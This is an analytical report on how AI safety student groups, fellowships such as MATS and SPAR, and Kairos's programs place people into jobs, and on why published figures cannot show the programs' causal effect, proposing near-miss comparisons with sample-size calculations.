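MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* lists six employers that people from the group have joined: two frontier labs (Anthropic and OpenAI), three nonprofits (Redwood Research, METR and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute). It also mentions other alumni in policy, government and nontechnical roles.

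The list shows that at least one person went to work for each employer. It doesn't show what share of alumni did, because it gives neither the number at each employer nor the total number of alumni. Six people would be enough to produce the list, which would be 3% if the group has had 200 members, the smallest number that fits "hundreds". The list would also be accurate if half of those members worked at Anthropic. It doesn't separate safety teams from the rest of OpenAI or Anthropic either. Some of these people might have joined these employers without the group, since it accepts independent researchers and people who have already done safety research.

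*AISST’s 2024 Summer in Research* (2024), from Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, describes over 24 papers by the group's members. It names 16 of those members and gives the position most of them held at the time.

| Position given in 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| Harvard undergraduate | 6 |
| PhD student or postdoc | 3 |
| Working at a frontier lab | 2 |
| Fellow joining the US AI Safety Institute | 1 |
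| None given | 4 |

The two at labs were Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, and Eddie Zhang, who was on leave from a Harvard PhD to work at OpenAI. The group doesn't say which team Zhang was on. Two out of 16 is 13%, but this isn't a placement figure either, because the group chose people who had published research that summer. A former member on a pretraining team would have been less likely to publish and so to appear. More than a third of the 16 also hadn't graduated yet.

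Benjamin Edelman is the clearest case of someone going from a student group through a fellowship to an employer. He was a member while finishing a Harvard PhD in computer science in 2024. He and Zhang worked on a paper which found that a chess model trained only on games by players below a certain level could play better than that level. Edelman then became an incoming fellow of TechCongress, which places technical experts in government, and was due to work at the US AI Safety Institute. Zhang, who came from the same group and had similar skills, was at a lab.

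Marks took a different route to Anthropic. He organized the Harvard and MIT introductory course in 2022, was a postdoc at Northeastern University, and had joined Anthropic by autumn 2024. The group mentions no fellowship in between. Because he taught the course rather than being recruited by it, his move to Anthropic is weak evidence of what the group did for its students.

Some people who were important to the pipeline have left it. According to Stanford EA's *Meet the Team*, Kuhan Jeyapragasan founded SERI, where MATS began, with other members of Stanford's effective altruism group. He also set up AI safety programs at Harvard and MIT, and now works on strengthening democracy at Civitech.

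Stanford's AI safety group had taken 100 students through its discussion courses by mid-2023, according to the Post, but the group doesn't appear to have published what they did next. The groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge don't appear to have published placement counts either. The nearest substitute is BlueDot's count for its 2022 course, whose organizers worked with Cambridge students at the time. But the course was online and for people in many places, so the count doesn't describe a university group's members.

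The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which tries to start groups at universities without one, calls the groups at MIT, Harvard and Berkeley some of the field's strongest talent pipelines. It cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which university groups were the most common influence on careers. Because the survey covered people already in the field, it suggests that many of them had been in a group, but it doesn't show how many group members enter the field. Groups could be the most common influence on these workers even if, for example, only 50 of 1,000 group members had gone on to work on catastrophic risks.

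### Pathfinder and SPAR

Kairos, founded in mid-2024, runs two programs that sit between university groups and research fellowships such as MATS. Pathfinder supports the students who organize groups, and SPAR gives people their first research project.

Pathfinder took its present form in July 2025, when Open Philanthropy handed its funding of AI safety groups to Kairos, which combined it with its own mentoring program for organizers. A new group gets $500 to start, then a budget that the organizers draft with their mentors. The mentors are experienced organizers, and Pathfinder says many of them have worked at METR, RAND, MATS, Redwood Research or the US AI Safety Institute, a list that includes no frontier lab. Kairos reports that Pathfinder had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries in fall 2025. These fellows are organizers, so a job placement figure for them would leave out nearly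 all the students in their groups.

Only 37 of the top 100 US universities have an AI safety group, according to the Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds.

SPAR is part-time and remote, and its projects last three months, so students can do one alongside a degree. It had 309 participants on 80 projects in fall 2025. For spring 2026, it offered more than 130 projects, with mentors from Google DeepMind, RAND, Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. Participants can therefore meet lab researchers. In advertising its May 2025 career fair, however, SPAR (2025) named METR, MATS, Constellation and Goodfire, none of which is a frontier lab.

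Getting into SPAR has become harder. It received 6,000 applications for its autumn 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos says many of the extra applications were weaker, though the number of strong ones also rose.

### The 80 people Kairos found

In 2026, Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. In its announcement, Kairos (2026) said that a recent "shallow retrospective" had identified around 80 people who took full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after one of its programs.

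Kairos based its count on all its past program data, not a survey. It had an AI agent search for participants who now worked full-time in AI safety. Staff checked each person the agent found and counted only those at organizations they considered "mission-aligned" in AI safety or policy. This check should have removed most people the agent included by mistake, but it couldn't add people the agent had missed, so Kairos is probably right to call the count conservative.

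Kairos did not say how many participants it searched. In fall 2025, it said it had trained over 600 people in its first year. If the spring 2026 SPAR round had about as many people per project as the one before, it added roughly 500 more. Eighty out of 1,100 is about 7%. The true share could be higher because the agent missed some people, or lower because the data may also have included participants from the several SPAR rounds run before Kairos took over the program. The share is probably higher for older cohorts, since many of the most recent participants are still students.

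Kairos also didn't say where the 80 alumni work, and it's unclear whether a job at a frontier lab could count as mission-aligned. If lab jobs didn't count, the 80 exclude alumni on the labs' safety teams. If Kairos counted Anthropic as a safety organization, the 80 could include people who do capabilities work there. A list of the 80 names with employers and teams would settle this, and Kairos must already have most of that information, since its staff checked every person.

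Kairos believes a large fraction of these people got into the field mainly because of its programs. Its reasons are that it reaches people early, that many of them had no contact with other AI safety programs, and that it surveys participants before and after. It hasn't published how many of the 80 had taken part in no other AI safety program. SPAR also feeds into MATS, so some of the same people may appear in MATS's 80%. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* audited 17 training programs, including SPAR and Pathfinder, and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part.

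In the retrospective, Kairos estimates that its most promising participants now need five to nine months to start doing useful work, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. It attributes the change mostly to a greater sense of urgency, which has led some people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. The estimate covers only the best participants, roughly the top tenth of SPAR and the top 30% of Pathfinder, and Kairos chose them itself. If the estimate is right, students who joined a group in 2025 could already be working at labs or nonprofits, and the lists that groups published before then would miss them.

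Kairos is also building Talent Commons, a database in which training programs can share information about participants and job applicants with employers. Kairos wants the database to help measure what the programs achieve. People will be able to opt out, which would leave gaps, but a single record of someone's path from a student group through SPAR and MATS to an employer would keep each program from counting that person separately.

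## What employers say about whom they hire

A shared record like Talent Commons would tell employers where a candidate trained, but MATS found in 23 interviews in late 2025 that most employers put more trust in a colleague who has worked with the candidate. Those interviews and an earlier round in early 2024 are the best available evidence on why employers choose some fellows over others, though MATS has an interest in finding that employers value what it provides.

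### What the labs wanted in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and policy experts, for between 30 minutes and two hours each. They promised everyone anonymity and published only a combined view, so outsiders can't tell which lab wanted what. They sorted researchers into three types:

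- Connectors link theory to experiments and come up with new research directions. Evan Hubinger, MATS's first mentor, is one of the examples.
- Iterators run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is an example.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects or communicating results.

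Safety teams at the labs wanted Iterators most and Amplifiers second. They had a long backlog of experiments, as well as questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Nearly every role also required very good software skills, because a weak developer could be overwhelmed by a lab's huge codebase. Nonprofits with fewer than 10 staff also wanted Iterators most, while those with 10 to 30 needed Amplifiers more than Iterators.

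Few organizations wanted Connectors, although many applicants to MATS hoped to become one. MATS responded by favoring Iterators when it selected participants, which probably contributed to the program's shift from theory to experiments.

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disagreed with the ranking. The team considered managers its most important hire at the time, and was struggling to find people with a technical background who liked managing and believed in its research. MATS's side argued in reply that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a lab still needs far more Iterators in total. If both are right, the number of openings for fellows depended on hiring managers, whom fellowships rarely produced.

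The low demand for Connectors is harder to interpret. Most small organizations form around one person's research idea and then hire people to pursue it. One reader compared asking them how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants.

### What had changed by late 2025

John Teichman conducted all 23 of the later interviews in the fourth quarter of 2025. He spoke to hiring managers, research leads and funders at organizations MATS chose from across the field, including labs, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. MATS Research describes its 2026 review of the interviews as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. The review doesn't report how many of the 23 interviewees worked at labs or how many held each view.

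Employers complained mainly about a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Even an organization with plenty of money can take on only as many juniors as its senior researchers have time to mentor. So employers are extremely selective and look for people who can set their own direction and contribute almost immediately. They need to avoid bad hires, and they learn more from the endorsement of a researcher they trust than from a degree, an interview or even a publication.

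Fellowship mentors can give that kind of endorsement, and employers want more of them. Some asked for a standard evaluation from each mentor, covering qualities such as research judgment, speed and independence. Some thought a three-month project was too short to show whether someone can do good research without close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four to five times as many people but would produce less research.

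Internal headcount limits kept some large, established organizations from growing, even though they had the capacity. MATS doesn't name them. If any were labs, the number of fellows they hired in a given year may reflect a budget decision more than the quality of the candidates.

At the labs, safety research and implementation are separate jobs. Researchers develop and test ideas, and implementation staff put them into products. Implementation staff must, for example, make a model refuse more harmful requests without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. According to MATS, nobody can study this work outside a frontier lab, and it takes engineering skills that people usually develop over years in industry. The first claim is a little too strong, because outsiders can measure some of these trade-offs on open models, but they can't practice on a lab's own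 systems.

Labs mostly fill implementation jobs with engineers they already employ. Outside fellows have a better chance at research jobs, especially if they are experts in a specific area, such as testing language models. A lab could double its safety staff mainly by moving its own engineers, without creating many openings for fellows.

Employers also expected AI to change whom they need. Some lab teams said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, as AI agents began to write entire features. Senior engineers notice when the agents' code is badly designed, but juniors often accept it, and others then have to rewrite what they build. Employers expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. Most of the technical organizations also thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, a reversal from 2024.

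These forecasts deserve less weight than what employers said about their current hiring. In 2024, interviewees' predictions about future needs differed. When a reader asked in 2026 how well the earlier findings had held up, MATS said it hadn't formally checked. Its impression was that the three types were still useful, but that labs increasingly wanted Iterators with excellent judgment about what to work on.

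### How many fellows there are for each job

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation estimated that around 20 research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows that year. They based their wider argument on two years of running programs, their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They didn't publish a list of the programs or the number of fellows in each.

No one appears to have counted the safety research jobs that labs and nonprofits open each year. The closest available figure is Kairos and Constellation's remark that "a few thousand researchers" work in the field. Estimating new jobs from that figure requires knowing how fast the field grows and how many people leave. The table below assumes both rates because neither has a reliable source.

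| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the field | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Growth over the year | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Leavers replaced | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Jobs opened | 400 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| Jobs per 100 fellows (at 2,250 fellows) | 18 | 53 | 107 |

The range runs from a severe shortage of jobs to roughly one job per fellow. Two further adjustments matter, and they have opposite effects.

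Many of the fellows probably aren't looking for a job, especially the students who do SPAR alongside a degree. SPAR may have taken about 1,000 people in 2026, judging by its number of projects in spring and its plans for autumn. If the estimated total includes them, only 1,000 to 1,500 fellows came from other programs. Some of those people did more than one fellowship and so are counted twice. But the total could also be too low, because programs can grow faster than planned. Kairos expected just over 200 people in SPAR's fall 2025 round and got 309.

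Fellows also compete for jobs with experienced engineers, academics and people who finished a fellowship in an earlier year. If these competitors took half of the 1,200 jobs in the middle case, 600 would remain for the 1,000 to 1,500 fellows outside SPAR, or 40 to 60 jobs per 100 fellows. This is the most plausible result, but different assumptions about growth would change it a lot. It also covers all employers, so only some of the jobs are on the labs' safety teams.

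Kairos and Constellation report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants. This suggests a surplus of candidates, but a smaller one than the number of applicants implies. If 30 qualified people apply for each job and each applies for 15 jobs, there are only two qualified people per job.

### Too many researchers and too few managers

Kairos and Constellation argued that the programs train the wrong mix of people. They counted about seven fellowships for non-research work, with around 300 fellows a year. They also estimated that the existing routes for field builders, who run programs and bring people into the field, led to only five to ten hires a year. Organizations told them that the hardest people to hire were generalists such as program managers, recruiters and grantmakers, along with founders, communications staff and chiefs of staff. Such a vacancy often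 drew hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five met the basic requirements.

According to Kairos and Constellation, ambitious beginners choose research because it has a clear career path, from BlueDot through ARENA and SPAR to MATS and a junior research job. An aspiring manager might run a university group and then hope to be hired. The two organizations also think additional researchers now add less than they used to, especially outside the top 10%, because the field already has more good ideas than people who can carry them out.

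Fellowships train seven or eight researchers for every fellow in another role, but this imbalance isn't by itself evidence of a shortage of non-research staff. By Kairos and Constellation's own estimate, the field employs a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, or roughly ten to one. The number of qualified applicants per vacancy is better evidence, though it is anecdotal and depends on how strictly employers define "qualified". These employers wanted competence, a strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety.

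Employers can sometimes hire experienced managers from other fields without requiring knowledge of AI safety. According to the 2024 interviews, organizations often succeeded in hiring Amplifiers who knew little about it. Kairos and Constellation say this can work for finance, law and human resources, but that program and talent managers need to understand the field well enough to spot opportunities an outsider would miss. The 2024 interviews also indicated that too few Amplifiers were coming from other fields to meet demand.

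Kairos and Constellation say generalists are harder to find than researchers. They don't claim that generalists matter more, which others doubt. They reject the idea that research fellowships could supply generalists, because in their experience few fellows move into other roles. They also argue that motivated beginners can learn generalist work quickly enough to be useful even if very powerful AI is less than three years away.

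The critics announced their own solution, the Generator Residency, along with the critique, so they had a reason to emphasize the gap. The residency was to give 15 to 30 people a budget and mentors to run their own projects from June 15 to August 28, 2026. Its organizers hoped to find jobs within a year for most of the residents looking for work, so results aren't due until mid-2027. By November, two more programs had come out of it, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). One is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the other prepares technical people for policy work in Washington.

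MATS's interviews support part of the critique. The employers it interviewed lacked senior researchers who could supervise, while those Kairos and Constellation studied lacked people to run programs and organizations. More junior researchers would fix neither shortage.

### What fellows work on

Fellows' research topics also help show how well training matches demand. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the projects and mentor streams publicly listed by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labeled each by theme. Garg had been applying for research assistant jobs in AI safety for several months, mostly without success, and regarded each project as a bet by senior researchers on what will matter. Mentors propose projects for their own reasons, so the lists may not match the jobs on offer.

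SPAR has published its own breakdown of the more than 130 projects in its spring 2026 round:

| Topic | Projects | Share of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, evaluations and control | About 58 | 45% |
| Policy and governance | About 45 | 35% |
| Security | About 21 | 16% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 18 | 14% |
| Biosecurity | 11 | 8% |
| Philosophy of AI | 7 | 5% |
| AI welfare | 6 | 5% |

The shares add up to well over 100% because some projects fall under several topics. They also count projects, not people.

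The largest category is a good match for the labs, which told MATS they would consider outsiders with expertise in evaluations. It is a worse match for policy employers, who wanted people who had learned how a government works by being inside one. They told MATS that placements in real policy processes were worth far more than standalone projects. A remote, part-time research project can teach someone to write a good policy paper, but not how a congressional office makes decisions.

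Demand can change quickly, as it has in mechanistic interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team moved away from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering whole models and now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now favors research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved and detecting misconduct that its written reasoning doesn't reveal.

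A fellow who spent 2024 breaking a small model into its parts still has useful skills, but both teams now want those skills for different problems. Mentors can quickly tell fellows about such changes. Callum McDougall, for instance, co-authored work with Smith, founded ARENA and supervises at LASR. Fellows have a harder time practicing on what Lindsey's team studies, because outside programs usually can't give them access to the internals of Anthropic's models.

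### Where the surplus goes

Fellows who don't find a job straight away often stay in the field on temporary funding. About 70% of Pivotal's recent fellows continued on fully funded extensions of up to six months, and around three-quarters of MATS fellows also stay on. Some are finishing good projects rather than waiting for a job, but extensions also delay signs of a job shortage. Independent research, common among MATS's earlier alumni, has a similar effect.

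Fellows can also take another kind of job at a lab, even if safety is their goal. Labs separate research from implementation and usually fill implementation jobs from within, so a fellow who wants one may do better to join as an ordinary engineer and move later. Until then, career records would show that person among the lab staff outside the safety teams. Some will never move, because a transfer depends on an opening, their manager and whether they still want it.

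Because employers prefer people who need little supervision, fellows with industry experience have more choices than recent graduates. An experienced engineer rejected by a safety team can still get a well-paid job at the same lab or elsewhere in technology. A new graduate may need a PhD, a second fellowship or a few years in ordinary software work before safety employers will hire them.

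## Why no published figure shows what the programs cause

An employer's reasons for choosing a fellow and a program's data on where its alumni went don't show what the program caused. A program's counterfactual effect is the difference between what its alumni did and what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so evaluators estimate it from similar people who didn't take part. No AI safety training program appears to have published that comparison.

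### The audit of 17 programs

In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited what 17 programs publish about their own results. The programs included MATS, LASR Labs, ARENA, SPAR, Pathfinder, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp, Talos, ERA and Anthropic's fellowship. The auditor was new to AI safety, had no stake in the programs and had attended none of them. The auditor used AI to search for the figures, then checked each one against the program's live page.

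| What the program published | Programs out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group, including a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures it had chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method next to its headline figure | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |

Every program that mentioned a counterfactual effect had estimated it by asking participants.

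The auditor thought that the programs with the most money shared the fewest details. BlueDot, whose 25% figure is undefined, has raised $35 million. AI Safety Camp, the only one of the 17 to publish a full outside assessment, has never had a grant from a major funder. Kidd replied that the camp probably commissioned the assessment because its fundraising had gone badly, and that well-funded programs had little reason to do the same. His explanation is plausible, but it implies that funders weren't asking for this kind of evidence.

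Some details in the audit are wrong or out of date. The auditor wrote that Kairos's retrospective looked at around 80 people, but that was the number the retrospective found in safety jobs. The audit also lists MATS as having 60 fellows per cohort, half the number in summer 2026. Neither affects the main finding, and nobody who replied to the audit, including Kidd, pointed to a published comparison it had missed. ML4Good, which wasn't among the 17, said the audit had prompted it to publish its own assessment.

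The audit covers only what programs publish. A program could have followed up its rejected applicants privately.

### When a placement adds someone to the field

According to the auditor, a placement makes the field larger or better only if the person would not have got the job without the program and the employer would not have hired someone equally good instead. If either condition fails, the program has at most changed who does the job.

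If 20 alumni join a lab's safety team, the placement figure is 20 whether the program added two people or 12. It added two if 12 of the alumni would have joined without the program and the lab would have found equally good people for six of the other eight posts. It added 12 if only four would have joined without it and the lab would have found equally good people for four of the other 16.

Either condition is hard to check for a lab hire. For example, one respondent to MATS's 2024 survey was about to pause a PhD and join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic, which studies "model organisms", models deliberately trained to misbehave. This person might have joined Anthropic a few years later, after finishing the doctorate, in which case MATS made the hire happen sooner but didn't add a researcher. Following similar PhD students whom MATS turned away would give some idea of how likely that was.

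Whether Anthropic would otherwise have hired someone equally good for the post is harder to find out. That depends on who else the team was considering, how good they were, and whether the team would have hired one of them or waited. Only Anthropic could know this, and it may not have kept a record.

Employers' accounts of hiring support different answers about whether the programs add researchers to labs. Vacancies attract so many qualified applicants that a lab should usually be able to find someone else, but a team that trusts only one candidate may prefer to leave the post empty. If a team has a fixed number of posts, hiring a fellow means hiring one fewer person from elsewhere, whereas a team that can expand whenever it finds someone good might gain a researcher.

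The effect on the field also depends on what the candidate who loses out does next. The field still gains someone if that person takes a nonprofit job that would otherwise have stayed vacant, but not if they give up and go into ordinary software work.

The auditor suggested asking hiring managers, at the time of each hire, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. Data on how long vacancies stay open and how often employers readvertise them would also help. The closest evidence the auditor found was a report from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that 15 of its headhunting placements were people the employer hadn't otherwise been considering. Without those placements, the employers might still have hired someone just as good.

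A program can be useful to a lab without meeting either condition. One reader of the audit pointed out that a selective fellowship does some of the employer's screening. Even if a lab would have found an equally good researcher without the fellowship, it benefits from reading 20 applications instead of 500.

### What alumni say MATS did for them

MATS has published more of its alumni's own estimates of the program's effect than most programs have. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.

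The 78% figure can't refer to all 72 respondents, because that would be 56 people and only 49 (68%) had published any alignment research. It is probably 78% of those 49, or about 38 people, which is roughly a quarter of the 157 or so alumni. The figure also combines "possibly" with "probably", and someone who thinks there was a 20% chance of writing nothing without MATS could honestly choose "possibly". The most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong, which is much easier to produce than a conference paper.

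The survey provides less evidence about jobs. About 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. When MATS asked how the program had helped in these hiring rounds, 49% said it had increased their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them career capital that employers could recognize. Only 8% said the program hadn't contributed.

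In MATS's 2025 survey, better skills were the most common single answer, just ahead of a stronger résumé. According to the written summary, alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials, but this is true only if you combine the answers about connections and credentials.

A program that improves people's skills can make them worth hiring regardless of who else applies. A better résumé or a reference may only move them ahead of equally able candidates, which helps the alumni but gives the lab nothing but a quicker search.

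The case that a program made a difference is stronger for alumni who founded organizations than for those who took jobs. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without the program. He did not take a job that someone else would have filled, and Apollo went on to create jobs for others. Jesse Hoogland was more modest about Timaeus, saying he thought its research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later.

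Some alumni saw drawbacks to having done MATS. One machine-learning engineer said they would plausibly have become a better engineer by staying in their job. Another said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS and was less than 70% sure that this was a good thing. These answers at least suggest that respondents felt free to criticize the program.

These survey answers are weak evidence of what MATS causes, even if everyone answered honestly. Respondents had to imagine being rejected by MATS, without knowing which other fellowship, job or mentor they would have found. People also tend to give a lot of credit to a formative few months they have just had. Respondents had probably done better than the alumni who didn't answer, and the survey came from the program that had trained them and might still help them with a reference.

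About 30% of respondents said they would have come to MATS without the stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. The auditor considered this possibly the most significant finding in the survey, because people that motivated would probably have found their way into alignment research anyway. That's a fair worry, but motivated people can still need a mentor, and some may have been willing to work unpaid for ten weeks because they believed the program would do more for their career than anything else open to them.

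### Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants

The auditor proposed comparing fellows with the applicants who came closest to getting in. It could use past cohorts, so no program would have to change how it admits people. With some refinements that came up in the discussion afterwards, it would go like this:

1. Choose the outcome and the method of analysis before looking at any data, and publish both with a date. The auditor proposed full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome, with publications as a secondary one.
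2. Take the applicants' scores or rankings from a past round and find the cutoff between the last person admitted and the first person rejected.
3. Pick the applicants just above and just below it.
4. Look up what both groups were doing at 18 months, using LinkedIn and conference proceedings. The person doing this shouldn't know who got in.
5. Compare the two groups.

The simplest comparison subtracts one group's success rate from the other's. A more careful method, regression discontinuity, estimates how outcomes rise with the score on each side of the cutoff and measures the jump at the cutoff. Ability should rise smoothly with the score, so a jump where admission begins is probably the effect of admission.

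The method relies on people near the cutoff being much alike, and they probably are. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, an unsigned MATS analysis, describes fine ranking within the top fifth of applicants as "largely guesswork". The auditor also cited a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating barely changed over time, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. One of the two strongest performers was initially rated below average.

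The useful cutoff for the study is the one in the MATS mentors' rankings, between the 126 people who received offers in summer 2026 and the 63 on the waiting list. MATS also has a cutoff on its computer-scored rubric, which decides which applicants reach the mentors. That cutoff is unsuitable because MATS found that mentors almost never ranked applicants who had only just passed it, so nearly everyone just above or below it ended up without a place.

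Many near-miss applicants return to MATS in a later round or go to LASR or Anthropic. The comparison would therefore measure what MATS adds when many other fellowships already exist. That is useful for a MATS funder to know, but the comparison would understate what fellowships achieve as a whole.

To study lab hiring, the researcher would also have to record each person's employer and team. The same data could show whether a fellowship makes someone more likely to join a lab's safety team, or to join a lab in any job.

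Programs collected these scores to choose participants, so they shouldn't simply reuse them for another purpose. The auditor recommended removing names from the data and either asking past applicants for consent or documenting a legal justification. Future application forms could include a consent checkbox.

One reader who had rated hundreds of applicants for programs such as ML4Good objected that some programs admit everyone above a fixed standard, so their cutoff isn't arbitrary. The reader still expected little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates. A bigger objection was that ML4Good runs its boot camps mostly for the best three participants in 15, and a comparison at the cutoff would leave them out. The auditor answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is probably true of entering the field, but a good mentor could still make their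 work much better, and a comparison at the cutoff wouldn't detect that.

### How many people the comparison needs

Suppose half of the near-miss applicants work on AI safety after 18 months, and the fellowship raises this to 70%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. With p₁ and p₂ for the two success rates and p for their average, the number of people needed in each group is:

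n = (1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p is 60%, so n is (1.36 + 0.57)² ÷ 0.04, or about 93. The first term guards against false alarms and the second against missing a real effect. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, from a British brain research unit, gives 95 for the same case. Its other values show how quickly the requirement grows when the effect is small:

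| Share without the fellowship | Share with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 40 |
| 60% | 80% | 83 |
| 50% | 70% | 95 |
| 70% | 80% | 295 |
| 50% | 60% | 389 |

MATS's summer 2026 waiting list is too small to reliably detect an effect. Comparing its 63 people with the 63 lowest-ranked people who received offers would give only about a 63% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70%. Two rounds of that size would raise the chance to about 90%. Most other programs are far too small to detect such a rise on their own, since LASR takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30.

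A regression discontinuity design needs more people than a randomized trial because the analysis has to separate the effect of admission from the effect of a higher score, and the two are closely correlated. According to a World Bank blog, it needs 2.75 times as many if scores follow a bell curve around the cutoff, and four times as many if they are spread evenly. That would mean about 256 to 372 people in each group instead of 93. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* found a larger requirement using data from four real studies. The design needed 9 to 17 times as many schools or students, mainly because researchers can use only the cases close to the cutoff.

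MATS's mentors ranked 189 people in summer 2026, about as many as the 186 the simple comparison needs in total. The careful version would therefore take roughly three or four rounds of that size in theory, and 9 to 17 if MATS's data behaved like the education data. MATS's earlier cohorts were smaller, and the summer 2026 fellows won't reach the 18-month mark until late 2027.

The auditor therefore favored pooling several programs, even though the study then couldn't show which of them worked. A reader who works at a funder of such projects worried that a study with too few people would find no effect and that everyone would conclude the programs don't work. Another reader pointed out that this would be a mistake, since failing to detect an effect doesn't show there isn't one. A small study could still report a range of possible effects, and a range from 5 points worse to 35 points better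 would at least rule out the idea that MATS is responsible for nearly all of its placements.

### What the design found for research grants

The auditor's model for such a study is *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018), which examined a Dutch grant of €250,000 for researchers who had recently finished a PhD. The funder ranked applicants and set a strict cutoff, so the paper could compare people one or two places above it with people one or two places below.

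The grant helped people's careers without measurably improving their research. Of the applicants just above the funding line, 26% later won a midcareer grant, compared with 10% of those just below. Ten to 16 years after the competition, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the narrow losers. But Bol and colleagues found no jump at the line in publications or citations.

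A fellowship could work the same way. If fellows got more lab jobs than near-miss applicants but did no better research, the fellowship would mostly be helping them as a credential. Professorships are limited in number, as posts on a lab's safety team often are, so some winners probably got jobs that would otherwise have gone to other people. The near-miss comparison can't measure this, because it tracks applicants and doesn't show whom the employer would otherwise have hired.

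Much of the gap in midcareer grants arose because only 40% of the narrow losers ever applied for one, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. A gap between MATS fellows and near-miss applicants could likewise come partly from rejected people giving up. Kidd has written that it would be "deeply unfortunate" if many people were turning away from AI safety because they can't break in. If rejection drives people out, that harm would show up in a near-miss study as a benefit of admission.

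The Dutch result may also be unusually large. Researchers later repeated the analysis with 14 funding programs from six funders in Europe and North America. Near the cutoff, 20% of funded applicants won later funding, compared with 18% of unfunded ones. Detecting a difference that small would take about 6,000 people in each group, far more than all the AI safety fellowships together could supply. A study of a few fellowship cohorts could detect an effect only if it were large.

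### Kidd's replies

In a long reply to the audit, Kidd repeated his argument that MATS exists mainly to speed up careers. He had given his reasons earlier, in a reply to Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp. He said that training a researcher takes a long time, many people drop out, and much of the knowledge passes from person to person through a small group of mentors. He thinks that without MATS, junior researchers would get grants, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answered their emails.

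MATS accepted about 15% of applicants when he wrote that, and he described many of those it rejected as very proficient. Finding out what happened to them would test his account directly, because they went without the program.

He also argued that the strongest applicants would go elsewhere if they had a better option, since MATS pays less and carries less prestige than a job at Redwood Research or METR. This suggests that most fellows had no such offer when they accepted, though they might have had one six months later even without MATS.

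The auditor replied that a focus on speed makes the comparison easier. A researcher can look up the time from application to first safety job for both fellows and applicants who were narrowly rejected. This measure is also more informative than whether someone has a job on a certain date, so a study of it might need fewer people.

Another reader, who works in global health, proposed a randomized trial in which MATS would choose fellows by lottery from its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that mentors, whom he called MATS's main client, volunteer their time and want to choose their own fellows. He also thinks that one weaker cohort could do real damage because very capable AI may be only a few years away, and that MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

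These are reasonable objections to a lottery, at least for the most sought-after mentors. As the auditor pointed out, they don't apply to the near-miss comparison, because it uses decisions that mentors have already made. The wait isn't a problem either, because by October 2026 more than 18 months had passed since the admission decisions for every MATS cohort up to winter 2024–25.

Kidd did offer some arguments for a trial, saying that MATS might be choosing fellows badly without knowing it and might be able to fix that quickly and cheaply. He also suggested faster ways to get some evidence, such as having a panel of experts rate the research that fellows produce by the end of the program.

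He also said that the evidence may already exist in Coefficient Giving's unpublished investigations of MATS. He first suggested that these might be better than an independent study, because Coefficient Giving employs most of the people who can judge AI safety research. Other readers replied that a grantmaker tries to find the best available grant, not to measure what a program caused, and that outsiders can't check an unpublished analysis. Even if the unpublished work is excellent, applicants and other donors can't use it.

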